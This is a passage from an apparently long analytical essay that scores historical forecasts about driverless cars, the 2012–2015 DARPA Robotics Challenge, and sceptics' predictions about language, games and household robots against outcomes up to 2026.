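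Thrun moved from "assistance" to "any kind of incident" partway through the forecast, and its accuracy depends on what he meant by "incident". Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in California last quarter, or one every 166,000 miles, counting any contact, however minor and whoever caused it. By that standard, Thrun's million miles is still six times too high. Crashes that seriously injure someone are much rarer than one in a million miles, so he would be right if he meant those.

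Progress looks much smaller when measured by human assistance. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in the same quarter, or about once every 206 miles, only twice the distance Thrun gave for 2007. But in 2007 a person in the car had to take over before something went wrong, while a Waymo taxi usually stops or waits and asks for advice. Counting requests for help would therefore badly understate the progress, though it does show that a driverless service still needs people.

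Thrun was right to be cautious about sales. In January 2008 he said he was not confident of seeing driverless cars in showrooms within a decade, according to CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?*. He thought it was technically possible in that time but that regulations stood in the way. He was probably wrong about the obstacle, at least in the United States. Nevada passed a law allowing driverless cars in 2011 and California did so in 2012, years before any company had a car that could safely do without a driver.

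### What General Motors and Google said

The ten-year goal that Thrun doubted came from General Motors (GM), which had sponsored Boss. Larry Burns, its head of research, said the company planned to test driverless technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018. He expected people to use a driverless mode on highways first and to drive themselves on local streets.

GM's forecast relied heavily on the race. When GM extended its partnership with Carnegie Mellon in June 2008, the university called the race result "an emphatic proof point that autonomous technology is real" (Carnegie Mellon, 2008). But success on a closed course was weak evidence for a date ten years later. Urmson and his colleague Red Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's team, were more careful in an article that spring. *Self-Driving Cars and the Urban Challenge* (Urmson and Whittaker, 2008) argued that the car industry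 had the most potential of any field for intelligent systems, a claim about importance rather than timing.

GM came close to its date, but with a less capable product. In 2017 it began selling Super Cruise, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways but required them to watch the road. Honda offered the first car that let drivers look away, three years after GM's date. GM planned its own version for 2028.

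Google forecast a shorter wait. In October 2010 the New York Times wrote that even the most optimistic predictions put deployment more than eight years away, which was right. Two years later, at the signing of California's driverless-car law, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until people could try the technology, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). He said many Google employees would test the cars within a year and the public would get them "several years after that".

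Google carried out the first stage roughly as planned, lending cars to employees for their freeway commutes and filming them. Some played with their phones or dozed, although they were supposed to be ready to take over. Google therefore gave up on a car that shared the driving with its owner and concentrated on one that did all the driving, which was harder and delayed the public stage. Waymo began free trial rides for selected families in Phoenix in 2017, within Brin's five-year forecast, but with an employee at the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public three years later.

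Levandowski said in early 2013 that Google expected to release the technology within five years, in a form still to be decided. Almost any release in that period would therefore have fulfilled the forecast.

Urmson made the best-known statement of the period in a talk in March 2015. His elder son was 11 and could take a driving test in four and a half years, and the BBC's *TED 2015* (2015) quotes Urmson as saying, "My team are committed to making sure that doesn't happen". The remark was partly a joke, and it is fairest to judge it as a target. That July, Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) used it to introduce him to students. The four and a half years ended in the autumn of 2019, when no city had a driverless service open to everyone. Waymo's public service in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, began only in 2025.

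| Speaker | Made | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrun | 2007 | 1,000 miles between takeovers | 2010 | About 2015 | 5 years, too early |
| Thrun | 2007 | A million miles before any incident | 2020 | Not yet, if minor collisions count | At least 6 years, too early |
| Thrun | 2007 | Cars drive themselves | 2027 or 2032 | Taxi service in 2020; mass use not yet | 7 or 12 years, too late, or no score yet |
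| Thrun | 2008 | Probably no driverless cars in showrooms | 2018 | There were none | None |
| Burns, GM (sponsor) | 2008 | Cars with a driverless mode for highways | 2018 | Honda in 2021, in slow traffic; GM not yet | 3 years, or at least 8 for GM, too early |
| Brin, Google (employer) | 2012 | People can experience the cars | 2017 | Trials in 2017; no driver from 2020 | None, or 3 years, too early |
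| Levandowski | 2013 | Google releases the technology in some form | 2018 | Trials in 2017; no driver from 2020 | None, or 2 years, too early |
| Urmson | 2015 | His son will not need a licence (target) | 2019 | No public driverless service until 2020 | Missed |

The size of the error depends mainly on what was forecast. Forecasts of a limited public service were at most three years too early, which is very good for robotics. Cars that customers could buy or lease arrived at least three years later than forecast, and then only with a driverless mode for traffic jams on motorways. None of the veterans clearly forecast when driverless cars would account for most miles driven. If Urmson's remark meant that such cars would be normal by 2020, it is already six years off, and the error will probably exceed twenty years.

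### Why the dates were too early

One explanation is rare events. A car meets ordinary traffic every day, but it may drive for months before it meets a flooded underpass or a police officer waving it through a red light. As engineers solve problems, the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. A team needs 1,000 miles of testing to see ten failures when its car fails every 100 miles, but 300,000 miles when the car fails every 30,000.

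If this explanation is right, a service limited to certain streets should arrive much sooner than a car that can go anywhere, because the company can leave out places where its cars struggle. Limited services did arrive much sooner. The explanation also accounts for the ten years between Google's 100-mile routes and its public service. Waymo still sometimes has to withdraw part of its service, and this year it stopped using freeways for more than two months.

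A single serious failure can also end a programme. GM bought the driverless car company Cruise in 2016, and by 2022 Cruise was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in 2024.

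Deaths are so rare that Waymo's death rate can't yet be compared precisely with the American average. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo has passed 300 million autonomous miles. At the current American average, that much driving would involve about four deaths.

Commercial interest explains less of the difference between forecasts. The companies did give earlier dates than Thrun gave as a professor. GM wanted to look inventive at a trade show, and Brin was speaking beside a governor who was signing a law that Google wanted. But part of the difference arose because they were forecasting different things, and a highway mode is easier to achieve than mass use. Some people with money at stake were also cautious. Bryan Salesky, who had led software development for Boss, wrote in 2017, while running the driverless car company Argo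 AI, that anyone expecting such cars all over cities within a few years was out of touch with the state of the art.

The third explanation is that reporters dropped the speakers' conditions, and they did. Engadget reported GM's plan for a highway mode under the headline *GM plans to have driverless cars on the road by 2018* (2008), although the article included Thrun's doubts. Autocar's headline cut two years from Thrun's estimate. The BBC reported Urmson's hope for his son as a plan to make the technology "standard on roads within five years", and ITPro's *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020* presented it as an unqualified prediction.

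When the forecasts are read with the conditions their makers attached, GM's error falls from at least eight years to three, if another company's car counts, and Brin's disappears on a generous reading. Thrun attached no conditions to his million-mile forecast, so it remains wrong. Careless reporting therefore explains much of the veterans' reputation for wild optimism, but rare events better explain the errors they actually made.

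### Second thoughts

Urmson publicly revised his forecast in March 2016, a year after the remark about his son, when he told an audience in Austin that driverless cars might be three years away or thirty, depending on the place. By 2019 he was running Aurora, a driverless technology company. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes an interview in which he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years. He thought Americans would start to see them in a handful of cities in about five to ten years, and everywhere in 30 to 50 years.

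This forecast has done well so far. Waymo had roughly 700 cars and served parts of Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in mid-2024, and it now serves more than a handful of cities. Urmson expected driverless cars to be everywhere sometime between 2049 and 2069. He had learned to give separate dates for separate events, which would have improved nearly every forecast in the table.

Levandowski overcorrected in 2022, when he told Bloomberg that the combined revenue of every driverless taxi and truck company was probably closer to zero than to a million dollars. He had a point about the cost. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division of Google's parent company that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion last quarter on revenue of $372 million. But Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, so a reader who had taken Levandowski's disappointment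 as a forecast would have been badly wrong.

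## The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2012 to 2015

In 2012, five years after its last race for driverless vehicles, DARPA began a contest for robots that could work in damaged buildings. *DRC post mortem* (Kohlbrecher, 2016) traces the idea to a study of the first 24 hours of the Fukushima accident. DARPA wanted robots that could use ordinary vehicles and hand tools, and that someone with little or no robotics training could direct over a poor radio link. DARPA particularly emphasized "task-level autonomy", in which a robot given the command "Open the door", for example, would find the handle, apply the right force and move its limbs without further instructions.

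### From simulation to the finals

The contest had three stages. In June 2013 teams guided a simulated robot through three tasks, and DARPA lent each of the best teams an Atlas, a humanoid from Boston Dynamics. In December 2013, 16 teams brought real robots to a speedway near Miami for the trials, eight separate tasks worth 32 points in all. Cords supplied the robots with power, and ropes caught them if they fell. SCHAFT, a company from Tokyo, scored 27 points. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida came second with 20, and the Korean university KAIST scored only 8. Four teams scored at least half the points, though Gill Pratt, who managed the programme, had said beforehand that he would be thrilled if even one did.

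The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Robots had to do eight tasks in a row within an hour, without cords or ropes. Each of the 23 teams had two runs, and the better one counted.

The finals were easier than DARPA had planned. In 2014 it announced that nobody would be allowed to help a robot that fell, but at the finals people could put a robot back on its feet for a time penalty. DARPA also reduced the number and difficulty of the tasks shortly before the event, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a paper about the University of Bonn's entry.

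IEEE Spectrum timed each task in KAIST's winning run:

| Task | What the robot had to do | KAIST's time |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Steer a small utility vehicle past barriers | Just over 1 minute |
| Egress | Get out of the vehicle | Under 4 minutes |
| Door | Open a door and go through it | Under 2 minutes |
| Valve | Turn a valve one full turn | About 3 minutes |
| Wall | Pick up a drill and cut a hole in a wall | About 11 minutes |
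| Surprise | Move a plug from one socket to another | 13.5 minutes |
| Rubble | Cross uneven blocks or get through loose debris | Under 5 minutes |
| Stairs | Climb a short flight | Under 7 minutes |

The drill and the plug took more than half the run. Both tasks required a precise grip, which is also what a household robot needs most. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) estimates that a person could finish the whole course in under five minutes. Calvert joined IHMC's team while it was preparing for the contest.

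### What the operators did

The operators sat out of sight of the course and knew only what the robot's sensors sent them. They had live video while the robot was driving outdoors. Indoors, DARPA let the fast link work only in short bursts. Between bursts they had only a link of 9,600 bits a second, which would take about 83 seconds to send a 100-kilobyte compressed photograph. DARPA expected these limits to favour robots that could carry on by themselves.

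Most teams divided the work between operator and robot similarly. For the valve task, an operator waited for a picture and a laser scan, then marked where the valve was. Software worked out its exact position and size, and the robot carried out a plan that the team had written for that task. Robots planned their own footsteps, which operators could correct, and kept their balance without help. IHMC's operators stepped through scripts one action at a time.

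Atkeson, Babu and colleagues concluded in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task. None could take an instruction such as "turn valve 204" and work out how to do it. Gill Pratt told MIT Technology Review in 2015 that the robots were "mostly just puppets".

Cutting the link therefore produced less autonomy than DARPA had hoped, and many teams waited for the connection to improve. The New York Times' *Korean Robot Makers Walk Off With $2 Million Prize* (2015) reported that robots often stood motionless for minutes, and that on the first day nobody completed the course until seven and a half hours after the start. Teams lost no points for waiting, and time was used only to break ties.

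MIT's team gave its Atlas robot as little help as possible, even where more would have been quicker, according to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*. The team scored 7 points in 50:25. IHMC also used an Atlas but let an operator take control when the robot seemed stumped, according to The Robot Report, and scored 8 points in almost exactly the same time. One pair of runs proves little, but teams clearly weren't penalized in the scoring for relying on people.

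Too little autonomy hurt some teams when their link to the robot failed unexpectedly. CHIMP, a Carnegie Mellon robot with four limbs and tank-like tracks, lost contact with its operators while driving on the second day and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues thought the robot could easily have stopped by itself, or even driven the whole course.

### Results and falls

| Team | Robot | Points | Time | Prize |
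|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | DRC-Hubo | 8 | 44:28 | $2 million |
| IHMC | Running Man, an Atlas | 8 | 50:26 | $1 million |
| Tartan Rescue, Carnegie Mellon | CHIMP | 8 | 55:15 | $500,000 |

Only these three teams completed all eight tasks. The median team scored 4 points, and four teams scored none.

Atkeson and colleagues reported that most of the humanoids fell and that no two-legged robot got up again. CHIMP was the only robot that did. Atlas could not reliably push itself up because it was too top-heavy and its arms were too weak. Robots on wheels and tracks also fell over or got stuck.

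The causes were mostly errors by the teams and their robots. Nobody pushed the robots, and Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any of them fell because it was moving too fast. The main causes were:

- **Operator error.** Each of the top six teams made at least one major mistake that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task.
- **Software bugs.** One helped to cause IHMC's fall on the stairs on the first day, despite extensive tests on a replica of the course.
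- **Errors of measurement.** The robot of a Japanese team, AIST-NEDO, misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it stepped off the rough terrain.

Small differences from the laboratory could disrupt a robot's program. Even KAIST's team had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practiced with. Shakey's painted rooms had hidden the same weakness in 1970.

The tasks were also harder because no robot held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall, though a person on rough ground would do both. A handhold makes balancing mechanically easier, but each new contact changes the equations the controller has to solve, so programmers avoided contact wherever they could.

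Atkeson belonged to WPI-CMU, the joint team of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, whose Atlas robot walked through both days without falling. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the team's software prevented falls. It continually estimated the capture point, the place on the floor where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest, and corrected the estimate for any force between the robot and its surroundings. If the capture point moved too far from the feet, the robot froze. In the drill task, the robot began to push itself over, stopped, and waited until an operator moved it back to safety.

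Careful operation took time, and WPI-CMU's first run ended about 30 seconds before the time limit. Tartan Rescue's operators tried to go as fast as possible. The team had chosen tracks for its robot, CHIMP, so that it would not have to worry about falling, but CHIMP fell and WPI-CMU's biped did not. The review's praise for careful operation is somewhat less reliable because it comes from members of WPI-CMU and relies on what teams reported about themselves. But the other teams' reports of their own mistakes support it.

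### Why the robot on its knees won

KAIST's leader, Jun Ho Oh, thought walking was still too risky because if "one single thing goes wrong, the result is catastrophic". He looked for the simplest way to avoid walking, and put motorized wheels on the robot's knees and casters on its feet. DRC-Hubo rolled on its knees between most of the tasks, and stayed kneeling to open the door and turn the valve. It stood only when it needed height or had to climb. Kneeling gave it a low centre of gravity and a wide base, so a mistake that would have toppled a walking robot usually just delayed it.

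The rest of the robot's body also suited the course. Its torso could turn to face backwards, so it climbed the stairs in reverse, with its knees out of the way and its camera pointed down at its feet. Fans and fins cooled the motors enough for them to take three to four times their rated current. In the rubble, the robot rolled feet first and pushed debris aside with its feet.

Wheels alone would not have won. Bonn's wheeled robot and NASA's four-limbed RoboSimian did not attempt the stairs, which limited them to 7 points. Hubo's design did not guarantee success either, since a team from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, entered another Hubo with wheels and scored 6.

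Practice probably accounted for much of the difference. KAIST trained outdoors for more than a month without safety cables, in strong wind and sunlight, and completed the course in about 30 minutes on average. IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most tasks at the rehearsal because they feared a fall would wreck their robots.

IHMC's walker finished only six minutes behind, even though falls the day before had damaged its hip. After the run, its operators had it walk in a circle to celebrate, but it lurched sideways and shut down, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. KAIST's victory is therefore good evidence that walking was unreliable in 2015, but weaker evidence that legs were the wrong choice for disasters. The floors at Pomona were mostly flat, and Oh complained that the course was too easy to show how well his robot walked.

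### What people expected from the contest

Before the trials, DARPA predicted that the robots would stumble like a one-year-old child. It expected that by the 2015 finals they would have roughly the competence of a two-year-old and would carry out commands such as "Close the valve" by themselves. Waseda University had made a similar comparison in 1973, when it likened WABOT-1 to an 18-month-old.

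Google was already hopeful enough about the technology to buy eight robot companies in the second half of 2013, including SCHAFT and Boston Dynamics. Andy Rubin, who ran the effort, said it needed a ten-year vision. SCHAFT then withdrew from the finals to work on its first commercial product. Rubin left Google in 2014. Google's parent company lost patience well before the ten years were up, selling Boston Dynamics in 2017 and closing SCHAFT in 2018, when SCHAFT had still not put a robot on the market.

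Gill Pratt expected the contest to bring advances that were 10 to 15 years away into successful use, according to Silicon Valley Robotics' *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. Jerry Pratt, who led IHMC's team, told Pellerin (2015) that this was the century of the humanoid robot and that the contest would make the decade of the humanoid robot come "maybe one decade sooner". Nobody can check how much the contest sped up these developments without knowing when they would have happened otherwise.

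That summer Gill Pratt published an essay, *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (Pratt, 2015). The title refers to a short period about half a billion years ago when animals rapidly became more diverse, perhaps because they had evolved eyes. Pratt saw similar conditions in robotics, where computing, data storage and communications were improving exponentially, and batteries and design tools were also getting better.

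Two newer methods would build on these. "Cloud robotics" would let robots use a network to share what they had learned. Deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from examples, would let them apply that knowledge to new situations. Each robot's experience could then improve all the others, and better robots would sell in larger numbers and gather more experience. Pratt thought it very difficult to predict whether or when this would happen, so the essay cannot be scored as a forecast.

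The public mostly saw the falls. IEEE Spectrum's compilation of them had 1.4 million views in its first month, ten times as many as DARPA's own. Popular Science called the contest a bust. A blog post, *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at Darpa Robotics Challenge*, replied that there had been few falls to film in 2013 because ropes had caught the robots. That is a fair point, and a film of falls is as selective as a company's film of successes. But viewers were right if they concluded that these robots were not ready for a real disaster. Atkeson and colleagues agreed that none of them could have coped with Fukushima.

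| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill Pratt: "thrilled" if one team scores half the points at the trials | 2013 | 2013 | Four teams did | Too pessimistic |
| DARPA: robots obey simple commands by themselves | 2013 | 2015 | No finalist did; IHMC's Atlas passed through a door in the laboratory by 2018 | About 3 years, too early, if one door is enough |
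| Gill Pratt: robots work without cords (target) | 2013 | 2015 | They did | Met |
| Gill Pratt: robots stay up, or survive a fall (target) | 2013 | 2015 | Most humanoids fell, and no biped got up | Missed |
| SCHAFT: a first commercial product (target) | 2014 | No date | Company closed in 2018 | Missed |
| Jerry Pratt: humanoids come a decade sooner | 2015 | No date | Impossible to check | No score |

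### People and companies after 2015

Several people and companies from the contest went on to build the next generation of humanoids. Jerry Pratt became chief technology officer of Figure in 2022 and later co-founded another humanoid company, Persona AI. Gill Pratt left DARPA to run Toyota's research institute, where Russ Tedrake, the leader of MIT's team, led robotics research. Samsung became the largest shareholder in Rainbow Robotics, which had developed DRC-Hubo with Oh's laboratory. Boston Dynamics replaced its hydraulic Atlas with an electric one in 2024 and worked with Toyota's institute to train it.

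It is hard to say how much of this the contest caused, because most of these people were already building robots before 2012. The contest probably gave them money, a deadline and a chance to see one another's failures. Its influence on the 2026 humanoid market looks smaller, since the five largest makers are Chinese and no team from mainland China competed in the finals.

DARPA did not hold another round and had never planned to. Atkeson and colleagues believed that further contests would have brought dramatic improvements, as the repeated races had for driverless vehicles.

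### Were the optimists right?

Robots did improve dramatically without another contest, judging by their speed through doors. In 2015 WPI-CMU's system took 9 minutes 23 seconds to get an Atlas through a pull door and 7 minutes 40 seconds through a push door. Calvert compares this with DoorMan, a 2025 program that takes a humanoid about 15 seconds on average and succeeds 83% of the time. DoorMan is at least 30 times faster than WPI-CMU's system, but at most eight times faster than KAIST's, which took under two minutes.

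DoorMan learned to open doors by methods rarely used in the contest, where the teams of 2015 wrote a separate plan for each task and asked an operator to find the door. Its developers trained a program by trial and error in a simulation with many varied doors, giving it perfect information about each one. They then trained a second version that used only camera images and tested it on a real robot.

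Robots can also get faster without learned movement. IHMC's newest humanoid, Alex, gets through doors in tens of seconds using action sequences that people wrote by hand. Calvert argues that a person can edit such a sequence quickly, whereas a learned program may need retraining. But Alex recognizes objects with neural networks trained on examples, so it also depends on progress that the contest did not measure.

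The contest did not test cost either. Oh estimated that each DRC-Hubo cost between $500,000 and $1 million, at least 25 times the price of 1X's NEO. Atkeson's team needed rubber gloves to touch its Atlas, which ran on 480 volts and went a few days at best between breakdowns. Cheaper and sturdier electric robots let far more people experiment.

The optimists of 2015 were therefore right that humanoids would improve quickly, but the results at Pomona gave them little reason to think so. Gill Pratt's essay was a better guide than the contest he had run, because in it he pointed to deep learning. His other main idea, robots that learn from one another's experience, has also become important, since companies now train one model on data from many machines.

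Progress has been slowest in disaster work, the purpose of the contest. In 2019 NASA and IHMC tried NASA's humanoid Valkyrie on a bomb-disposal exercise. The robot crossed uneven ground, opened a car door, took out a suspected bomb and put it in a containment vessel, according to *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents this as a feasibility study and calls for more research before anyone uses such a robot in practice. DoorMan runs on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, not on the robot, so the robot could lose its signal behind the thick concrete of a reactor building and be unable to open the door.

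## Roboticists who expected slower progress

Optimists made most of the famous robot forecasts, but some roboticists expected a longer wait. Their forecasts deserve the same scoring.

### Coles and the wait for language

In March 1975 L. Stephen Coles of the Stanford Research Institute told a workshop at Caltech that in 50 to 100 years a computer would be able to use "a respectable subset of natural language". Another speaker, Edward Fredkin, thought that a useful household robot was almost ready. Computers could hold conversations before robots could clean houses, although the two forecasts together implied that the robots would come about half a century earlier.

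Coles knew how hard language was, because he had written the program that translated typed English commands for Shakey. In the text of his talk that Caltech published, he expected the computer to call itself "I" with the right sound, grammar, meaning and context. ChatGPT could do this in writing in 2022 and aloud in 2023. Coles made his forecast almost half a century ahead, and the start of his range was only two or three years too late, though the end was about fifty years too late.

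Coles did not think he was being cautious. He compared the coming change to the revolutions of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, and admitted that he was going "out on a limb" by arguing that a machine that used "I" properly, in pursuit of its own goals, would be self-aware. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, so only the part about language is scored.

### Brooks's forecasts of 2018

Rodney Brooks directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, co-founded iRobot, and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of legless humanoid robots, mostly to factories. On 1 January 2018 he published forecasts about cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) argued that people tend to underestimate how long adoption takes after a first demonstration.

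Brooks dates his forecasts in three main ways: "no earlier than" a given year, such as 2028; "by" a given year, such as 2031; and "not in my lifetime," which means not before 2050. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020) gives the rules for marking them: green for a correct forecast, red for one that was too pessimistic, and blue for one that was too optimistic.

| Brooks's forecast | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
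|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | No earlier than 2021 | Phoenix suburbs, 2020 | 1 year, too late, if suburbs count |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 | 8 years, too late |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | 2026 | Correct |
| Laboratory robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2025 | Not yet | Correct |
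| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home | No earlier than 2026 | Not yet | Correct |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, 2023 | Correct by his reading |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Chatbots with memory of past conversations | Arguably correct; he says too early |
| Robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Not due | No score yet |
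| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Not due | No score yet |

Brooks's forecasts about physical robots have held up best. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reported that no laboratory had a home robot that could cross a cluttered house and handle even a single step. The closest result since then came from Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes in September 2026, which tested chores rather than steps. Even if those trials count, they took place in the earliest year he had said such a robot could appear.

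Brooks's package forecast specified that the robot would leave the package inside the house. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company filmed a humanoid getting out of a van and leaving a package on a front step. Brooks dismissed the film as theatre.

The companies Brooks was arguing against made much less accurate forecasts than he did. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that executives had made by 2017. By his count, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

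### The taxis that came early

Brooks's largest error concerned a driverless taxi service, which he did not expect before 2032. Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast, eight years early. But he introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark the forecast as simply wrong. The category covers events that appear to have happened but depend on people the public doesn't see. Waymo's cars ask remote staff for advice when they are stuck, so in his view they are not driverless.

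Brooks was already using this definition before the year the forecast failed, although adding a category that year looks convenient. He wrote in a January 2019 comment that a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". It is harder to say whether giving advice counts as operating the car. A remote worker may tell a Waymo to go round a parked truck, but the car does the steering and braking.

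Brooks also seems to have overestimated how often interventions happen. In 2025 he cited reports of one every one or two miles, but Waymo's figures for California last quarter average one every 206 miles. His point about scale is stronger, because during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos at dark traffic lights sent so many requests that the waiting cars blocked junctions.

By mid-2026 Brooks had relaxed the definition for another forecast, counting services with remote helpers towards the 50 cities. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) still declared himself right, eighteen months early, reasoning that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and could not multiply that by five in 2027. Waymo has grown faster than he assumed and was already in 14 cities by early September, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service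 to 3 major US cities*. He is still probably right, since Waymo would have to more than triple its cities by the end of 2027. But if he accepts remote help in this forecast, he should also accept it in the one he got wrong, so his eight-year error there stands.

The smaller taxi error is less certain. Brooks did not count Waymo's early service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, because few Americans would call Chandler a major city. His scorecards also give different dates for the forecast, 2022 in the 2020 scorecard and 2021 in later ones, although he says he has not changed that column. The difference is probably a copying mistake.

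### What "no earlier than" leaves out

The lists for cars and for robotics and AI contain 39 dates, counting "not in my lifetime" as a date. Of these, 28 are given as "no earlier than" and four are "not in my lifetime". These 32 forecasts can be wrong only if the event comes too soon, so they would be correct even if it never happened.

A forecast that something will not happen before a given year can be correct and still too optimistic. Brooks wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, which some readers found absurdly pessimistic. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. The forecast will be correct, but anyone who planned for 30% in 2027 would have been badly misled. In 2020 Brooks considered using pale blue to mark events that arrived years after his earliest date, and in January 2026 he judged that his forecasts had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

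A forecast is much harder to get right when it gives both an earliest and a latest date. The two lists have only three of these, and only the one about the "next big thing" in AI has been decided. He was right about the timing, since large language models took over public attention in 2023, the first year of his range. As he had predicted, researchers had already published the key idea. But he was arguably wrong about what would cause the excitement, because he had specified something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning. Around the start of 2023 he still thought the next big thing might be an approach that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

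By contrast, he marked his forecast about a conversational agent too harshly. He gave himself a failure because language models do not update themselves as they talk, but the forecast required only long-term context and talk without obvious repeated patterns. By 2025 the main chatbots could draw on earlier conversations, which meets the first condition. Whether they meet the second is subjective.

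Brooks's recent forecasts are more pessimistic and harder to check. In 2018 he expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available between 2030 and 2040. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he did not define "pathetic". In his January 2026 scorecard he also overstated some of his doubts about humanoids, writing that they had not demonstrated any practical work and could not get up after a fall. Japan's HRP-2 could get up in 2003, and a month after the scorecard Epoch AI described humanoids connecting battery packs in a factory, though it relied on the company's account.

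He has been least reliable about the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, may be "just around the corner". Nearly three years later, that collapse has not happened. He gave no date and said only "may", so the warning gets no score.

### Things machines were not supposed to do

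Coles and Brooks expected delays. Other sceptics thought that machines would never do certain things, or would do them only so far in the future that it made no practical difference.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best known of those who expected slower progress. In 1965 he wrote for RAND that chess programs could not play even at amateur level, and two years later an MIT program beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the day and had not ruled out better ones. His wider argument was that people rely on bodily skill and a sense of what matters, which rules cannot capture. This explains rather well why housework is hard for robots, but it includes no dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses his criticism as one of five cases.

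| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy, chess master: no computer will win a match against him within ten years | 1968 | 1978 | None did until 1989 | None |
| Coles: computers use a respectable part of language | 1975 | 2025–2075 | 2022 | 3 to 53 years, too late |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | 1979 | No date | Deep Blue, 1997 | Wrong, but no figure |
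| Piet Hut, astrophysicist: perhaps 100 years until a computer beats people at Go | 1997 | 2097 | 2016 | 81 years, too late |
| Kim Mun-sang, roboticist: conditions right for networked home robots in 5 to 10 years | 2006 | 2011–2016 | Not yet | At least 10 years, too early |

Levy bet money on his forecast against people including John McCarthy and Donald Michie, who ran two of the leading robot laboratories. Kim was far more cautious than the Korean ministry that wanted a robot in every home, but his dates were still too early.

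The pessimists made their worst mistakes about games and language, which don't require physical manipulation. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made a similar mistake about driving when they doubted that anyone could write rules for a left turn across traffic. Pessimists were also wrong about at least one problem in robotics, since many believed before 1996 that nobody could build a practical walking robot. So far, no predicted date for robots that can do general housework appears to have been too late. That could change quickly if household robots improve as fast as language models did.

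### Were the cautious people different?

Some people who built robots became cautious. Charles Rosen was frank about how often Shakey failed, and Honda's Hirai warned in 1999 that useful humanoids would take a long time. Hans Moravec and Joseph Engelberger also built robots but were less cautious. Engelberger thought he needed 14 months to prove that a home-care robot could work.

How roboticists explained earlier failures seems to have affected their forecasts. Brooks began building a humanoid called Cog in 1992, and he has published a slide from 1998 with much the same sales pitch that humanoid companies use today. He concluded that hands were the obstacle, and there was no trend from which to predict when that problem would be solved. Moravec watched the Stanford Cart fail and blamed slow computers. He was therefore pessimistic about the machines of the 1970s but optimistic about the future,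 because computers were getting faster every year.

A roboticist's commercial interests are a poor guide to how optimistic their forecasts will be. Brooks's current company, Robust.AI, makes robots for warehouses and factories, and when he criticized Waymo's use of remote staff, he added that his own robots need none. Pessimism about a rival technology can help a company sell its own. Moravec gave his most optimistic dates before he had a robot company. In 2003, the year he co-founded Seegrid, he moved his forecast for the universal robot from 2010 to 2020.

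Many of these roboticists were cautious in some forecasts and bold in others. In 2007 Sebastian Thrun expected driverless cars to take 20 or 25 years, but he also expected a car to go a million miles without an incident by 2020. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, and says he was "sucked into the hype". He was also bold about robots in his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, where he argued that the boundary between real machines and the emotional robots of fiction would break down within twenty years.

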